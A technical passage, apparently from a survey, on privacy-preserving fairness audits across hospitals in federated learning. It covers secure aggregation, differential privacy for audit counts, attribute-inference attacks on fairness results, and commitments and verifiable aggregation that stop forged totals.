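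Encryption has an advantage over masking when the parties are not all online at the same time. A hospital can send its ciphertext and disconnect, and if a hospital never sends one, there are no masks to remove. But enough key holders must come back online to decrypt the result, which is easier to arrange with hospitals than with phones.

| Parties | Dropouts | Who may see the total | Operation | Suitable method |
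|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few organisations | Rare | Aggregator and auditor | Sum | Masks; start again if a party drops out |
| A few organisations | Rare | Auditor only | Sum | Masks, plus one that only the auditor can remove |
| Hundreds of phones | Frequent | Aggregator | Sum | Masks with recovery from dropouts |
| A few to about 100 organisations | Some go offline after sending | Auditor only | Sum | BFV with any $t$ parties able to decrypt |
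| A few to about 100 organisations | Some, as long as $t$ remain | Parties, but not the aggregator | Sum with weights computed from hidden scores | Threshold CKKS with protected decryption |
| A few organisations | Rare | Nobody; the auditor learns only pass or fail | Comparison | Several servers holding pieces of the counts, or threshold TFHE |

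## What the published result reveals, and how much noise to add

Masks and encryption hide each hospital's counts, but the auditor still has to learn a result that depends on the patients' data. An exact gap between groups, even one of 16 points between two groups of 1,500, can reveal which group a particular person belongs to, especially if the same people take part in more than one audit.

### What an exact gap gives away

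*Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) studies companies that keep race and gender from the people who build their models. A separate compliance team holds these attributes and tells the developers the size of each model's gap. The developers know everything else about the people in the test data, including what each model predicts for them.

The developers can learn one person's group by submitting a model that accepts only that person, because the sign of the gap shows which group the person is in. The compliance team might notice such a strange model, but two ordinary models that differ in a single prediction work just as well. In the hospital example, the model flags 240 more patients in group 0 than in group 1, so the gap is 240/1,500, or 16.00 points. If a second model flags the same patients plus one more, the gap becomes 16.07 points when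 the extra patient is in group 0 and 15.93 points when the patient is in group 1.

The developers can extend this to everyone. Each gap is a sum over the people the model accepts. Each member of one group adds $1/N_0$ to the sum and each member of the other subtracts $1/N_1$, where $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the group sizes. Every audited model therefore gives one linear equation, and the developers can solve for every person's group once they have as many independent equations as people. They need far fewer if one group is small. Hamman and colleagues show that if $m$ of the $n$ people belong to the small group, a number of audits proportional to $m\log(n/m)$ is enough. For 40 people among 3,000, $m\log(n/m)$ is about 170, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor.

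In the federation, an attacker would need to know the model's prediction for each patient and have some influence over which models the hospitals audit. A software supplier that builds the model and handles patient records that omit ethnicity might meet both conditions.

### What a pass gives away

Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, need only the information that a model passed. Their attacker knows every column of the training data except the sensitive one, and also has a separate data set from the same population that includes it. The attack has two steps:

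1. The attacker trains a classifier on the separate data and uses it to guess each person's group, with a confidence score for each guess.
2. An optimisation program changes the guesses until the model looks fair on them, preferring to change those with the lowest confidence.

Suppose the first guesses imply that the model accepts 40% of men and 20% of women, but a certificate states that the rates differ by at most 5 points. Some guesses must then be wrong, and the program looks for them among the least certain.

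On the Adult census data, knowing that a model satisfied demographic parity raised the share of the attacker's guesses about gender that were correct from 81.4% to 85.8%. On a larger census data set, the share of correct guesses about race rose from 71.5% to 76.4%. Knowing that a model satisfied equal opportunity helped much less (80.5% to 80.7% on Adult), because equal opportunity concerns only people with a positive true outcome, who are a minority in these data. Keeping the certificate secret made little difference, because the attacker could instead estimate the model's fairness on the separate data, and 85.6% of the guesses on Adult were still correct.

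This attacker already knows a great deal, and the certificate improves the accuracy of mostly correct guesses by a few points. The experiment also used models adjusted to be fair on the data under attack. An audit on new patients reveals less about the training data, but the same correction would work on the audit sample for anyone who holds its other columns.

### A fairness score as a clue to the training data

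A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a person's record was in a model's training data. If the model predicts readmissions among patients with a certain disease, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. In the usual attack, the attacker trains "shadow models" that imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which records went into the shadow models, they can train a classifier to distinguish a model's behavior on its training records from its behavior on other records.

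Bendoukha and colleagues add the target's fairness score to this attack. They generate artificial training data with an adjustable amount of bias, so that the shadow models are about as unfair as the target. They train 50 attack classifiers from shadow models with different levels of bias. Against a model trained on Adult, attack accuracy rose from about 0.50, which is chance, to 0.63 as the shadow models' equal opportunity gap approached the target's. They report this as a gain of around 19%, which would fit a starting accuracy of 0.53 better than 0.50. Matching the demographic parity gap gave a gain of 15%.

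The experiment has several limits. Part of the data generator comes from a network trained on the original data set, so the attacker starts with access to the kind of records it is trying to identify. The generator also can't imitate a target that is more unfair than the generator's training data. The setting that changes the bias of the artificial data also changes other properties, so some of the improvement may come from more suitable data rather than from the fairness score. The result supports keeping each hospital's local score hidden during training, but it is weaker evidence against publishing one global gap after an audit.

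Adding noise to the published gap would hardly hinder either of the last two attacks, since both use the gap as a general fact about the model. An attacker who learns that the gap is 16.2 points instead of 16.0 can build nearly the same shadow models. Ferry and colleagues make this point about their own attack. But noise can stop someone from working out a patient's data by comparing exact results, and differential privacy defines that protection precisely.

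### Differential privacy for audit counts

Let $M$ be a procedure that turns an audit sample into a published result with some randomness. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in O]$$

With ε = 0.5, the factor is 1.65. If an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a patient is in the sample, no published result can raise that estimate above 62%, even if the attacker knows every other patient's record.

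The noise needed depends on the *sensitivity*, the most that one record can change the counts. Adding or removing one patient's record changes one of the eight cells by one, so the sensitivity is 1. Replacing one patient's record with another's can lower one cell by one and raise a different cell by one, so the sensitivity is 2. A protocol has to state which of these two changes it uses to define sensitivity, because the same noise that gives ε = 0.5 for adding or removing a record gives only ε = 1 for replacing one. The guarantee covers individual records, so it protects patients fully only if each patient appears once in the sample.

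The Laplace mechanism adds a random number $x$ with density

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2D}\,e^{-\varepsilon|x|/D}$$

to each count, where $D$ is the sensitivity. If a count changes by one, the density of any published value changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/D}$. Pentyala and colleagues use this mechanism with a sensitivity of 1. One draw per cell suffices because each person belongs to only one cell, and the auditor can then calculate any metric from the noisy counts at no further cost in privacy.

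Adding noise to the gap itself is harder. One patient can change the rate of a 1,500-person group by at most 1/1,500, but the standard mechanism has to allow for every possible sample, including one where a group has a single member and the rate can jump by 100 percentage points. Hamman and colleagues therefore adapt the noise to the actual data, while limiting what the amount of noise reveals. In their experiments, this gives more accurate answers than ordinary Laplace noise on the gap. Counts don't have this problem, because one person changes a count by at most one, however small the group is.

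### Noise in whole numbers

Masked counts are whole numbers modulo 10,000, so the noise should be too. El Bacha and colleagues use an integer version of the Laplace distribution, which gives each whole number $k$ the probability

$$\Pr[X=k]=\frac{1-p}{1+p}\,p^{|k|},\qquad p=e^{-\varepsilon/D}$$

Each step away from zero multiplies the probability by $p$, so changing the count by one again changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/D}$. With ε = 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1, the noise is zero 24% of the time, its standard deviation is 2.80, and its magnitude exceeds 10 about once in 200 draws.

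Rounding ordinary Laplace noise preserves the privacy guarantee when a single draw is added to a count. Adding rounded noise to a count of 480 gives the same answer as adding the unrounded noise and then rounding the total, and rounding a private result reveals nothing new. El Bacha and colleagues argue that rounding would break the guarantee, which is too strict for this case. The problem arises when several hospitals each round a piece of the noise, because the rounded pieces no longer add up to a Laplace draw.

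Noise can be negative. A cell with a true total of 0 and noise of −3 comes out as 9,997, so everyone must agree in advance to read numbers near the top of the range as negative. The auditor should keep negative counts as they are when adding cells together, because replacing them with zero would push the totals for small groups upwards.

### Full draws or shares of one draw

If one hospital added all the noise, that hospital could subtract it and see the exact totals. The simplest alternative is for every hospital to add a full draw of noise to each of its counts before masking them. The sum of the three draws has a standard deviation of 2.80 × √3, or 4.85.

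El Bacha and colleagues instead have each party add a share of the noise, and the shares add up to exactly one draw from the integer Laplace distribution. With $n$ parties, each share is the difference between two random numbers from a negative binomial distribution with shape $1/n$. This works because $n$ of these negative binomial numbers add up to one draw from a geometric distribution, and the difference between two geometric draws has the integer Laplace distribution. The total noise has a standard deviation of only 2.80.

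| Size of group | Full draw from each hospital | Shares of one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |
| 40 | 12 points | 7 points |

The table shows the standard deviation of one count divided by the size of the group. For the two large groups, the difference hardly matters. If the hospitals collect the four counts for demographic parity, shares of one draw give the gap a noise error of about 0.2 points, compared with a sampling error of 1.8 points. For a group of 40 where the model flags half, the sampling error of the flag rate is about 8 points, and full draws would add an error of similar size.

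Each hospital knows its own share of the noise and can subtract it. Bendoukha and colleagues mention that colluding parties can remove a large part of the noise this way. With three hospitals, one acting alone can remove a third of the noise variance. If Hospitals 1 and 2 collude, only Hospital 3's share still protects its patients, and that share is zero 56% of the time.

The hospitals can compensate by adding larger shares. The following values of ε come from the probabilities of the noise that remains after subtraction:

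| Each hospital adds | Standard deviation of the total | ε against the auditor | ε against one hospital | ε against two colluding hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of a draw | 2.80 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.55 |
| Half a draw | 3.43 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.14 |
| A full draw | 4.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Half a draw" means a share with shape 1/2, so any two hospitals' shares add up to one full draw. For three hospitals with 1,500 patients per group, full draws are better because they add very little error and protect against every coalition. In a network of hundreds of phones, full draws would add a lot of noise, and smaller shares are safe as long as enough phones are honest.

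Both methods rely on the hospitals to draw their noise honestly. A hospital that wants the model to pass could choose a number that helps it pass instead of drawing one at random. Pentyala and colleagues avoid this by having the servers draw the noise jointly. Each server contributes random bits, and the servers combine these into a random number that none of them knows. They convert this number into a Laplace draw and add it to the count while all these values stay hidden.

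### What repeated audits cost

Suppose the hospitals audit the model after each of 100 training rounds, using the same patients and ε = 0.5 each time. Changing one record can alter the probability of each result by a factor of up to $e^{0.5}$. If the noise is independent, these factors multiply to $e^{50}$, so the 100 audits together have ε = 50, which guarantees almost no privacy. If we allow a one-in-a-million chance of failure, more careful accounting lowers ε to about 39, which is no more useful.

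If the model and sample stay the same, an attacker can remove most of the noise by averaging repeated releases of a count. Averaging 100 noisy versions reduces the standard deviation from 2.80 to 0.28, and rounding the average to the nearest whole number gives the exact count about 93% of the time.

Keeping the total ε at 0.5 would limit each audit to ε = 0.005. The noise in one count would then have a standard deviation of 283 patients, or 19 percentage points for a group of 1,500, which is larger than the gap the audit is meant to measure.

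Pentyala and colleagues overlook that privacy losses add up across the 1,001 decision thresholds they search. Every person is counted in some cell at every threshold, so one record affects all 1,001 tables of counts. The protocol adds noise as if there were only one table. The paper states that the whole curve satisfies ε-differential privacy, but the simple rule of adding the losses gives 1,001ε.

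Using different patients in each of the 100 audits would avoid this problem, because each patient would appear in only one audit and face ε = 0.5 overall. The hospitals already have a statistical reason to audit a new model on new patients, and this is also a privacy reason to do so. If they first publish the group sizes to decide which groups are large enough to audit, that release also needs noise and uses up part of the total ε.

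### Publishing less

Auditing once, after training, is the easiest way to limit what the results reveal. The hospitals can also publish less, for example only whether the model passes, although an exact pass or fail isn't differentially private. In the earlier example, the model passes if the numbers of flagged patients in the two groups differ by less than 75. Suppose the difference is 74 or 75 depending on whether the model flagged one particular patient. Someone who knows all the other predictions can infer this patient's from the verdict. The probability of a pass is 1 at 74 and 0 at 75, so no finite ε bounds the ratio between them.

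Adding noise before the comparison solves this. With fixed group sizes, one changed prediction alters the difference by at most one, so a single draw of noise with a standard deviation of 2.80 patients gives ε = 0.5. The noise may make a model close to the limit pass or fail by chance. The hospitals can lower the limit by a few patients so that an unfair model rarely passes because of the noise. The privacy loss from repeated verdicts on the same patients still adds up. The attack by Ferry and colleagues also works almost as well with a noisy pass as with an exact one.

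Statistical offices often suppress small cells, for instance by hiding any count below 10, but this is weak protection on its own. If a group's public size is 40 and its cells are 14, 12, 11 and 3, anyone can recover the hidden 3 by subtracting the other cells from 40, so the hospitals would have to hide at least one more cell. Suppression also reveals that the hidden count is small, and a cell that appears in one audit and disappears in the next reveals that someone left. With basic masks, the aggregator sees every total before suppressing any, so suppression protects the counts only from the public.

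Suppression works better after noise is added. The hospitals then publish a cell only if its noisy count is large enough, and because this decision depends only on the noisy count, it reveals nothing beyond that count. But any suppression rule hides the small groups, where a serious disparity is hardest to detect. Merging small groups by a rule agreed beforehand at least keeps their members in the audit.

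### Whether CKKS error can serve as the noise

Bendoukha and colleagues argue that the error in decrypted CKKS results gives their protocol for fairer training differential privacy at no extra cost. They treat it as a case of the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normally distributed noise and allows a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. For ε below 1, the standard formula requires a standard deviation of at least

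$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;D}{\varepsilon}$$

To use encryption error for this purpose, a designer has to prove that the error has the right distribution and is large enough for every possible data set, and that one record cannot change the output by more than $D$.

Bendoukha and colleagues use the central limit theorem to argue that the total error is approximately normal, because it is the sum of many small errors. They also show that histograms of 1,000 measured errors have the expected bell shape. But differential privacy depends on rare results too, and 1,000 measurements provide almost no evidence about events with a probability of one in a million.

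A greater problem is the size of the paper's estimates of ε, which range from 5.9 to more than 100 for models trained on Adult, all outside the range where the standard formula holds. Two rows with the same encryption settings differ only in δ, which has no effect on the error, yet they list error variances of 0.003 and 0.35. The estimates use scaling factors of $2^{40}$ and $2^{50}$, while the experiments on accuracy and fairness use $2^{65}$ to keep the error small. A larger scaling factor means less noise and a larger ε, so the paper does not show good accuracy and the estimated privacy in the same system. Each estimate also covers only one round, and simple addition over the 300 rounds of training raises even the lowest estimate from 5.9 to 1,770.

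Moreover, the amount of error can depend on the data. Ogilvie (2023), in *Differential Privacy for Free?*, calls this a "critical barrier" to privacy. Multiplying two ciphertexts with messages $m_1$ and $m_2$ and errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ gives

$$(m_1+e_1)(m_2+e_2)=m_1m_2+m_1e_2+m_2e_1+e_1e_2$$

The error now depends on the messages. Larger messages produce more noise, so the spread of the result gives information about them. The variance formula in Bendoukha and colleagues' proof contains the size of the model update and the party's fairness score, but their calculation of ε treats the variance as fixed.

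He (2026), in *DP as a Discount*, restates a theorem by Ogilvie that allows for this. Let $T$ be the largest factor by which one record can change the standard deviation of the error, and let $K$ be the largest shift in the output, measured in standard deviations. With $L=2\ln(1/\delta)$, the result is differentially private if

$$\varepsilon>T^2K\sqrt L+\tfrac12T^2K^2+\tfrac12(T^2-1)L+\ln T$$

With δ at one in a million, a 5% change in the standard deviation requires an ε of about 1.5 even if the output does not change. A proof therefore has to bound $T$ very tightly. This can succeed for some computations. For example, Ogilvie reports ε ≈ 2 after 50 steps of training a ridge regression, a simple statistical model.

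The sensitivity in Bendoukha and colleagues' protocol is also unproven. They limit the influence of each record on one training step to a fixed value and use the same value as the sensitivity of the whole update. But a party takes many steps between updates, and a record that changes the first step also changes the starting point of every later one. The record can also change the party's fairness score, and therefore the weight of the entire update.

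An audit that only adds counts avoids two of these difficulties, because the amount of error doesn't depend on the counts and the sensitivity is 1. But the error is far too small. For ε = 0.5 and δ of one in a million, the formula requires a standard deviation of 10.6 patients, whereas the error in the earlier CKKS example was 0.012. The hospitals could enlarge the error by choosing a much smaller scaling factor, but each hospital knows the random numbers it used for encryption and could subtract part of the noise, as with the shares.

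Using the error as noise also means publishing it, which allows the key-recovery attack by Li and Micciancio. Rounding stops the attack by removing the error that was supposed to provide privacy. Noise flooding also stops it, and *DP as a Discount* proposes a way to count the same noise towards differential privacy, but the designer then has to add that noise deliberately, as with any other mechanism. For the hospitals, it is simpler to encrypt the counts with BFV and have each hospital add a full draw of integer noise before encryption.

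## Checking that the announced total is right

Suppose the aggregator wants the hospitals' model to pass the audit. It correctly unmasks a total of 480 flagged patients in group 1 but announces 720, the same number as in group 0. Both groups have 1,500 patients, so the demographic parity gap appears to be zero. Hospital 1 can't detect the false total from its own count of 120, which is compatible with either number. *LightVeriFL* (Buyukates, So and colleagues) points out that existing secure aggregation schemes do not protect the total from a server that forges it.

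The aggregator could also leave out a hospital. Without Hospital 1, the model flags 240 of 700 patients in group 0 and 360 of 1,300 in group 1. The gap shrinks from 16 points to 6.6, which is within a 10-point tolerance. The aggregator could also report a total of 480 to the hospitals and 720 to the auditor, and nobody would notice unless they compared the totals they received.

### Fixing the total with commitments

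Pedersen commitments expose all three kinds of cheating if everyone also agrees on who takes part. The hospitals and the auditor first choose a large prime $q$ and a set of $q$ numbers that they can multiply together, in which exponents work modulo $q$. They also choose two of these numbers, $g$ and $h$. To commit to its count $x_k$, hospital $k$ picks a random number $r_k$ below $q$ and publishes

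$$C_k=g^{x_k}h^{r_k}$$

Multiplying the three commitments adds up the exponents:

$$C_1C_2C_3=g^{x_1+x_2+x_3}\,h^{r_1+r_2+r_3}$$

The product is therefore a commitment to the true total, and anyone can compute it without knowing a single count. With $g=4$, $h=9$, multiplication modulo 2,027 and $q=1{,}013$, the commitments for group 1 could look like this:

| Hospital | Flagged in group 1 | Random number | Commitment |
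|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 517 | 390 |
| 2 | 160 | 72 | 978 |
| 3 | 200 | 306 | 1,032 |
| All | 480 (sum) | 895 (sum) | 283 (product) |

The check has four steps:

1. Each hospital signs its commitment and publishes it.
2. Once all three commitments are public, each hospital sends the aggregator its count and its random number, both masked.
3. The aggregator removes the masks and announces the two sums, 480 and 895. This is called opening the commitment.
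4. Anyone can multiply the three commitments to get 283, and check that $4^{480}\cdot 9^{895}$ is also 283 modulo 2,027.

If the aggregator announces 720 and 895 instead, the calculation in step 4 gives 677 and the check fails. If the hospitals add noise for differential privacy, they commit to the noisy counts, so the opened total is also noisy.

Two properties make this work. *Hiding* means that a commitment doesn't reveal the number inside it, so Hospital 1 can safely publish its commitment of 390. That commitment fits every count from 0 to 1,012, because for each count exactly one random number produces 390.

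*Binding* means that nobody can feasibly open a commitment to two different numbers. The small example is not binding, because 720 with the random number 226 also gives 283. The aggregator could find 226 by trial and error, or calculate it from the fact that $9=4^{282}$ modulo 2,027. Raising the total by 240 and lowering the random number by 669 leaves the commitment unchanged, because $282\times669$ has a remainder of 240 when divided by 1,013. In practice $q$ has about 77 digits, which rules out trial and error. But anyone who knows which power of $g$ equals $h$ can still forge an opening immediately, so the aggregator must not choose $h$. The hospitals can derive it by a public procedure, such as hashing an agreed sentence.

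An equalized odds audit repeats all this for eight counts, or uses one commitment for all of them. Behnia, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Machine Learning*, use such a vector commitment, which has a separate base for each entry:

$$C=h^{r}\,g_1^{\rho x_1}g_2^{\rho x_2}\cdots g_d^{\rho x_d}$$

Here $\rho$ is a secret key that all parties share but the server does not know, so only the parties can check the result. If an outside auditor has to check it, the hospitals can set $\rho$ to 1 and sign their commitments instead.

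A failed check doesn't show who cheated. The aggregator may have announced a false total, or a hospital may have sent a count that differs from the one it committed to.

### Fixing the list of participants

If the aggregator leaves out Hospital 1, its total of 360 correctly opens the product of the other two commitments. The check catches the omission only if everyone knows there should be three commitments.

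Protocols that tolerate dropouts cannot require this. *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can distinguish a malicious omission from a genuine dropout, so such protocols can offer only a weaker guarantee. Three hospitals can wait if one goes offline, so they can agree that a total is valid only if it opens the product of all three commitments.

If the clients have to repeat the sum, they should use the same commitments. Otherwise an aggregator that sees a fairness gap of 16 points could report a technical fault and hope for better counts on the next attempt. The signatures should also cover an identifier for the audit, so that nobody can reuse a commitment from an earlier audit.

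Everyone must also see the same commitments. If the hospitals publish them only through the aggregator, the aggregator could show the auditor a different set. A public bulletin board prevents this. With three hospitals, they can also prevent it by sending their commitments directly to the auditor and to one another.

### Schemes that failed their own definition

Researchers designed verifiable aggregation for training, where each party sends millions of model parameters in every round. A separate commitment for each parameter would be slow, so the early schemes used a *homomorphic hash*, a short fingerprint of a long list of numbers. Combining the fingerprints of several lists gives the fingerprint of their sum.

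Zhou (2026), in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, calls VerifyNet the first such scheme. VerifyNet combines homomorphic hashes with zero-knowledge proofs, but it requires a lot of communication and is slow to verify. VeriFL, by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2021), made the amount of verification data sent independent of the number of parameters. According to Wang, Polato and colleagues (2024), in *PriVeriFL*, both schemes need four rounds of messages for each sum.

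Jinhyun So helped to find a flaw in VeriFL's security proof in May 2022, and the lead author published a correction, Guo (2022), *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"*. The hash works like a Pedersen commitment without the random factor $h^r$, so the same input always produces the same hash. Once the parties reveal their hashes for the check, an attacker can guess a party's input, hash the guess, and compare the two hashes. The proof was supposed to show that the messages reveal nothing about an honest party's input beyond what the total reveals, but this is false when the input has only a few possible values.

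An attacker is unlikely to guess millions of model parameters but could easily guess audit counts. If Hospital 1 has 800 patients in group 0 and 200 in group 1, and the attacker knows these sizes, there are only 801 × 201 = 161,001 possible pairs of flagged counts. The attacker could quickly hash them all on a laptop and learn exactly how many of Hospital 1's patients were flagged in each group.

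The corrected VeriFL hashes the masked inputs, which are random and so cannot be guessed. The parties first commit to the seeds of their masks. The server then publishes the masked total and passes on the hashes. The parties sign the list of messages they received, to confirm that the server sent everyone the same ones, and only then reveal the information that removes the masks. This order also forces dishonest parties to fix the sum of their inputs before they see the result. The parties check the masked totals against the hashes later, one batch of sums at a time, so a party may receive a false total and discover this only afterwards.

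*VerSA* reports another leak, in which an attack on the verification mechanism of earlier work recovered 98% of the encrypted local models within 21 hours. It proposes a replacement in which all parties share secret numbers. Each party sends its input and a second version altered with these numbers, and the server cannot change both sums consistently without knowing the secrets. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (2022) says that VerSA needs no trusted entity for its setup, because the parties register public keys. However, *λ-SecAgg* (2023) notes that VerSA assumes no party colludes with the server. Zhou reports that VerSA's protocol also has known issues, and that other researchers have broken VOSA, which uses a second server for verification.

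A verifiable scheme can also fail by rejecting correct results. *On compeletness of EVP* finds that, in a protocol for organisations, a dropout makes honest parties reject a correct total. A claim that such a scheme is secure therefore has to cover accepting correct totals, rejecting false ones, and revealing nothing about the inputs in the process.

### Signatures that add up

The main alternative to commitments is a *homomorphic authenticator*, a signature that supports addition. If three hospitals sign their counts, anyone can combine the signatures into one that is valid only for the sum.

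Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025) combine these signatures with masks in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*. A trusted entity generates public parameters and can then go offline. Each party creates its own signing key and publishes the matching verification key on a bulletin board. In each round, it masks its update, signs it and sends the masked update and signature to the aggregator. The aggregator adds the masked updates, combines the signatures and returns both results. The parties then check the combined signature against the published keys of everyone who took part. The check fails if the aggregator adds a value of its own, because the aggregator cannot sign for any of the parties.

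"Multi-key" means each party has its own signing key, so a dishonest party cannot sign for the others. "Context-hiding" means the combined signature reveals nothing about the individual inputs beyond their sum.

For audit counts, this protocol has the same weakness as the original VeriFL. Each party signs its unmasked numbers and sends the signature to the aggregator, which also has the party's verification key. The aggregator can therefore test every possible table of counts until it finds one that matches the signature. Context hiding does not prevent this, because it protects only the combined signature, not the separate ones the aggregator receives. Bottoni and colleagues state that contributions remain hidden once signed, but this holds only for inputs that nobody can guess. The hospitals could solve the problem by signing their masked counts instead. If the masks use the same modulus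 as the signature scheme, they cancel in the combined signature as they do in the sum.

### Secret tags and a second server

Zhou uses simpler arithmetic and two servers. All parties share a secret list of random numbers, $k_1$ to $k_d$, with one number for each entry of the update. Party $i$ multiplies each entry $w_{i,j}$ by the matching secret number and adds up the results to get a tag:

$$b_i=\sum_{j=1}^{d}k_j\,w_{i,j}\pmod{R}$$

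The tags of all parties must add up to the tag of the total. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 for flagged patients in group 0 and 7 for those in group 1. Hospital 1, with 480 and 120 flagged patients, gets the tag 3 × 480 + 7 × 120 = 2,280. The tags of Hospitals 2 and 3 are 1,240 and 2,000, so the sum is 5,520. The true totals of 720 and 480 also give 5,520, while the false totals of 720 and 720 give 7,200.

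Each party splits its update and its tag between the two servers, as in PrivFairFL, and the parties combine the servers' sums. Neither server sees a total or a tag. A server that changes its sum has to guess a change that keeps the total and the tag consistent.

The scheme fails if a single hospital tells a server the secret numbers. The server could then lower group 0's total by 7 for every 3 that it adds to group 1's. Repeating this 24 times gives 552 flagged patients in each group. The tag of these totals is 10 × 552 = 5,520, so the check succeeds and the reported gap is zero. Zhou explicitly excludes this case, assuming that the parties follow the protocol and that verification is impossible if one of them helps a server forge the result. Assuming that hospitals follow the protocol is unwise when they want to pass the audit. *EIFL* (2026) also says that many verifiable schemes depend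 on all parties holding identical secrets, which it calls a serious security threat.

In *PRoVEFL*, Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) have the servers check one another. Each party encrypts its update, divides it among two or more servers and publishes $g^u$ for every entry $u$. When one server publishes a result, another compares it with these values. If they do not match, the honest server withholds its share of the decryption and the protocol stops. At least one server must be honest, but the parties may be malicious.

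The scheme can also verify multiplication, which Pedersen commitments cannot do by themselves. A server checks the product of two hidden numbers using a *pairing*, a function $e$ for which $e(g^x,g^y)=e(g,g)^{xy}$. This would be useful in an audit that publishes only a pass or fail, because it has to multiply hidden totals by hidden group sizes.

However, $g^u$ lacks the random factor $h^r$, so anyone can find a small count by trying every possible value. The security proof relies on the difficulty of recovering an exponent, but this protects only exponents that are hard to guess. PRoVeFL's main purpose is also unsuitable for an audit. It protects training from malicious parties by filtering out updates that look unlike the others. In the example, the hospitals' unusual counts cause the 16-point gap, so filtering them out would hide it.

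### Verification by the parties or by an auditor

In papers on secure aggregation, "verifiable" usually means that the parties can check the server. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), for example, describes the aim as giving "clients evidence" that the total matches what they submitted. A regulator needs more than this, because the hospitals and the aggregator may be colluding.

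| Scheme | Who can check | Main trust assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Pedersen commitments | Anyone | Nobody knows which power of $g$ equals $h$ | Two exponentiations to commit to a count, two to check a total |
| Bottoni and colleagues | The parties, or anyone with the public keys | An honest setup | For 1 million parameters, 2.8 seconds to sign and 10 milliseconds to check |
| Zhou | Parties that hold the secret numbers | The servers don't collude with each other or with any party | For 20,000 entries, 18 milliseconds of computation per party and 9.5 milliseconds to check |
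| Kasyap and colleagues | The other servers | At least one honest server | One or two exponentiations per entry to check, plus a pairing for some filtering rules; no separate timing |

The timings come from different computers and different tasks, so they do not show which scheme is fastest. Kasyap and colleagues timed the whole PRoVeFL protocol with a simple filtering rule. With 200 parties, 100,000 parameters and two servers, it took 0.18 seconds per party and 2.9 seconds per server.

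An auditor could run Zhou's check if the hospitals gave it the secret numbers, but a correct tag would prove little, since any hospital might also have given the numbers to a server. Signed commitments are better evidence. Hospitals 1 and 2 can collude with the aggregator and choose their own counts, but cannot change the 200 that Hospital 3 committed to. In *NIPVS-FL*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) also aim for public verification, but of model training with a malicious server.

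The auditor can rely on the commitments only if it knows the hospitals' signing keys, how they chose $h$, and which hospitals belong on the list. Each hospital also has to check that its own commitment appears on the board unchanged.

### Why eight counts are easier than a million parameters

An audit with eight counts and three hospitals needs 24 commitments. On a standard elliptic curve each is 32 bytes, so all 24 take up less than a kilobyte, and an ordinary computer can create and check them in a fraction of a second. The hospitals therefore don't need hashes, shared secrets or a second server, which mainly reduce the overhead for large models.

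The parties don't need a trusted aggregator if they sign their masked numbers and publish them on the board, because anyone can then add them up. In the earlier example, the hospitals sent 5,979, 8,637 and 5,864, which add up to 480 modulo 10,000. With 1,000 parties and a million parameters, each party would have to download a billion numbers to check the total this way.

The hospitals should still publish their commitments first. If Hospital 3 waits until the other two masked numbers are on the board, it can add them, subtract the two masks it shares with those hospitals, and learn that their total is 280. It could then choose a count that closes the gap. A commitment forces it to choose before it knows the others' total. The commitment also fixes the number that any later proof must be about. Such a proof matters because a hospital can commit to a false count and the total will still open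 correctly.

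## Checking that each party's counts are true

Suppose Hospital 2 flagged 160 patients in group 1 but commits to 400. The commitments still open correctly, and the network's total for group 1 rises from 480 to 720, the same as for group 0. The demographic parity gap falls from 16 points to zero. If the audit tolerates a gap of 10 points, 90 extra patients would be enough for the model to pass. To bring the equalized odds gap to zero, Hospital 2 would have to misreport only 78 predictions, 51 for patients who returned and 27 for patients who did not.

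To say that a hospital's counts are true is to make four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What a dishonest hospital can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The count is possible | Range proof | Report 400 instead of 160 |
| The counts match a committed list of records | A proof for each record that it belongs to exactly one cell | Put patients in the wrong cells |
| The predictions come from the committed model | Zero-knowledge proofs of the predictions, or joint computation of them | Invent, alter or omit records |
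| The records are genuine | Signatures from outside bodies, spot checks, outside data | Collude with the outside body |

### Range proofs

To prove that a hidden count $x$ lies between 0 and 1,023, a hospital writes it in binary, commits to each of the ten digits and proves that each is 0 or 1. The auditor raises each digit's commitment to the matching power of 2 and multiplies the results. If the hospital chose its random numbers to match, the product equals $C$, the commitment to the count. For an upper limit of 800, the hospital also does this for $800-x$, whose commitment anyone can compute as $g^{800}/C$. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, in which the hospital proves that the hidden number appears in a public table of all permitted values.

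Range proofs rule out impossible counts. Without them, Hospital 2 could report −200 flagged patients in group 0, which would lower that group's total to 480 and also close the gap. If the group sizes are public, Hospital 2 can also open the product of the commitments to its four counts for group 1 to prove that they add up to 800. But a false count of 400 still passes all these tests, because Hospital 2 does have 800 patients in group 1.

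If the hospitals add noise for differential privacy, they need separate range proofs for the count and the noise, because a noisy count can be negative. With ε = 0.5, limiting the noise to between −30 and +30 would reject an honest draw about once in four million. A dishonest hospital could still choose +30 for group 1 and −30 for group 0, which would narrow the gap by 4 points.

### Fairness as a Service: one encrypted cell per record

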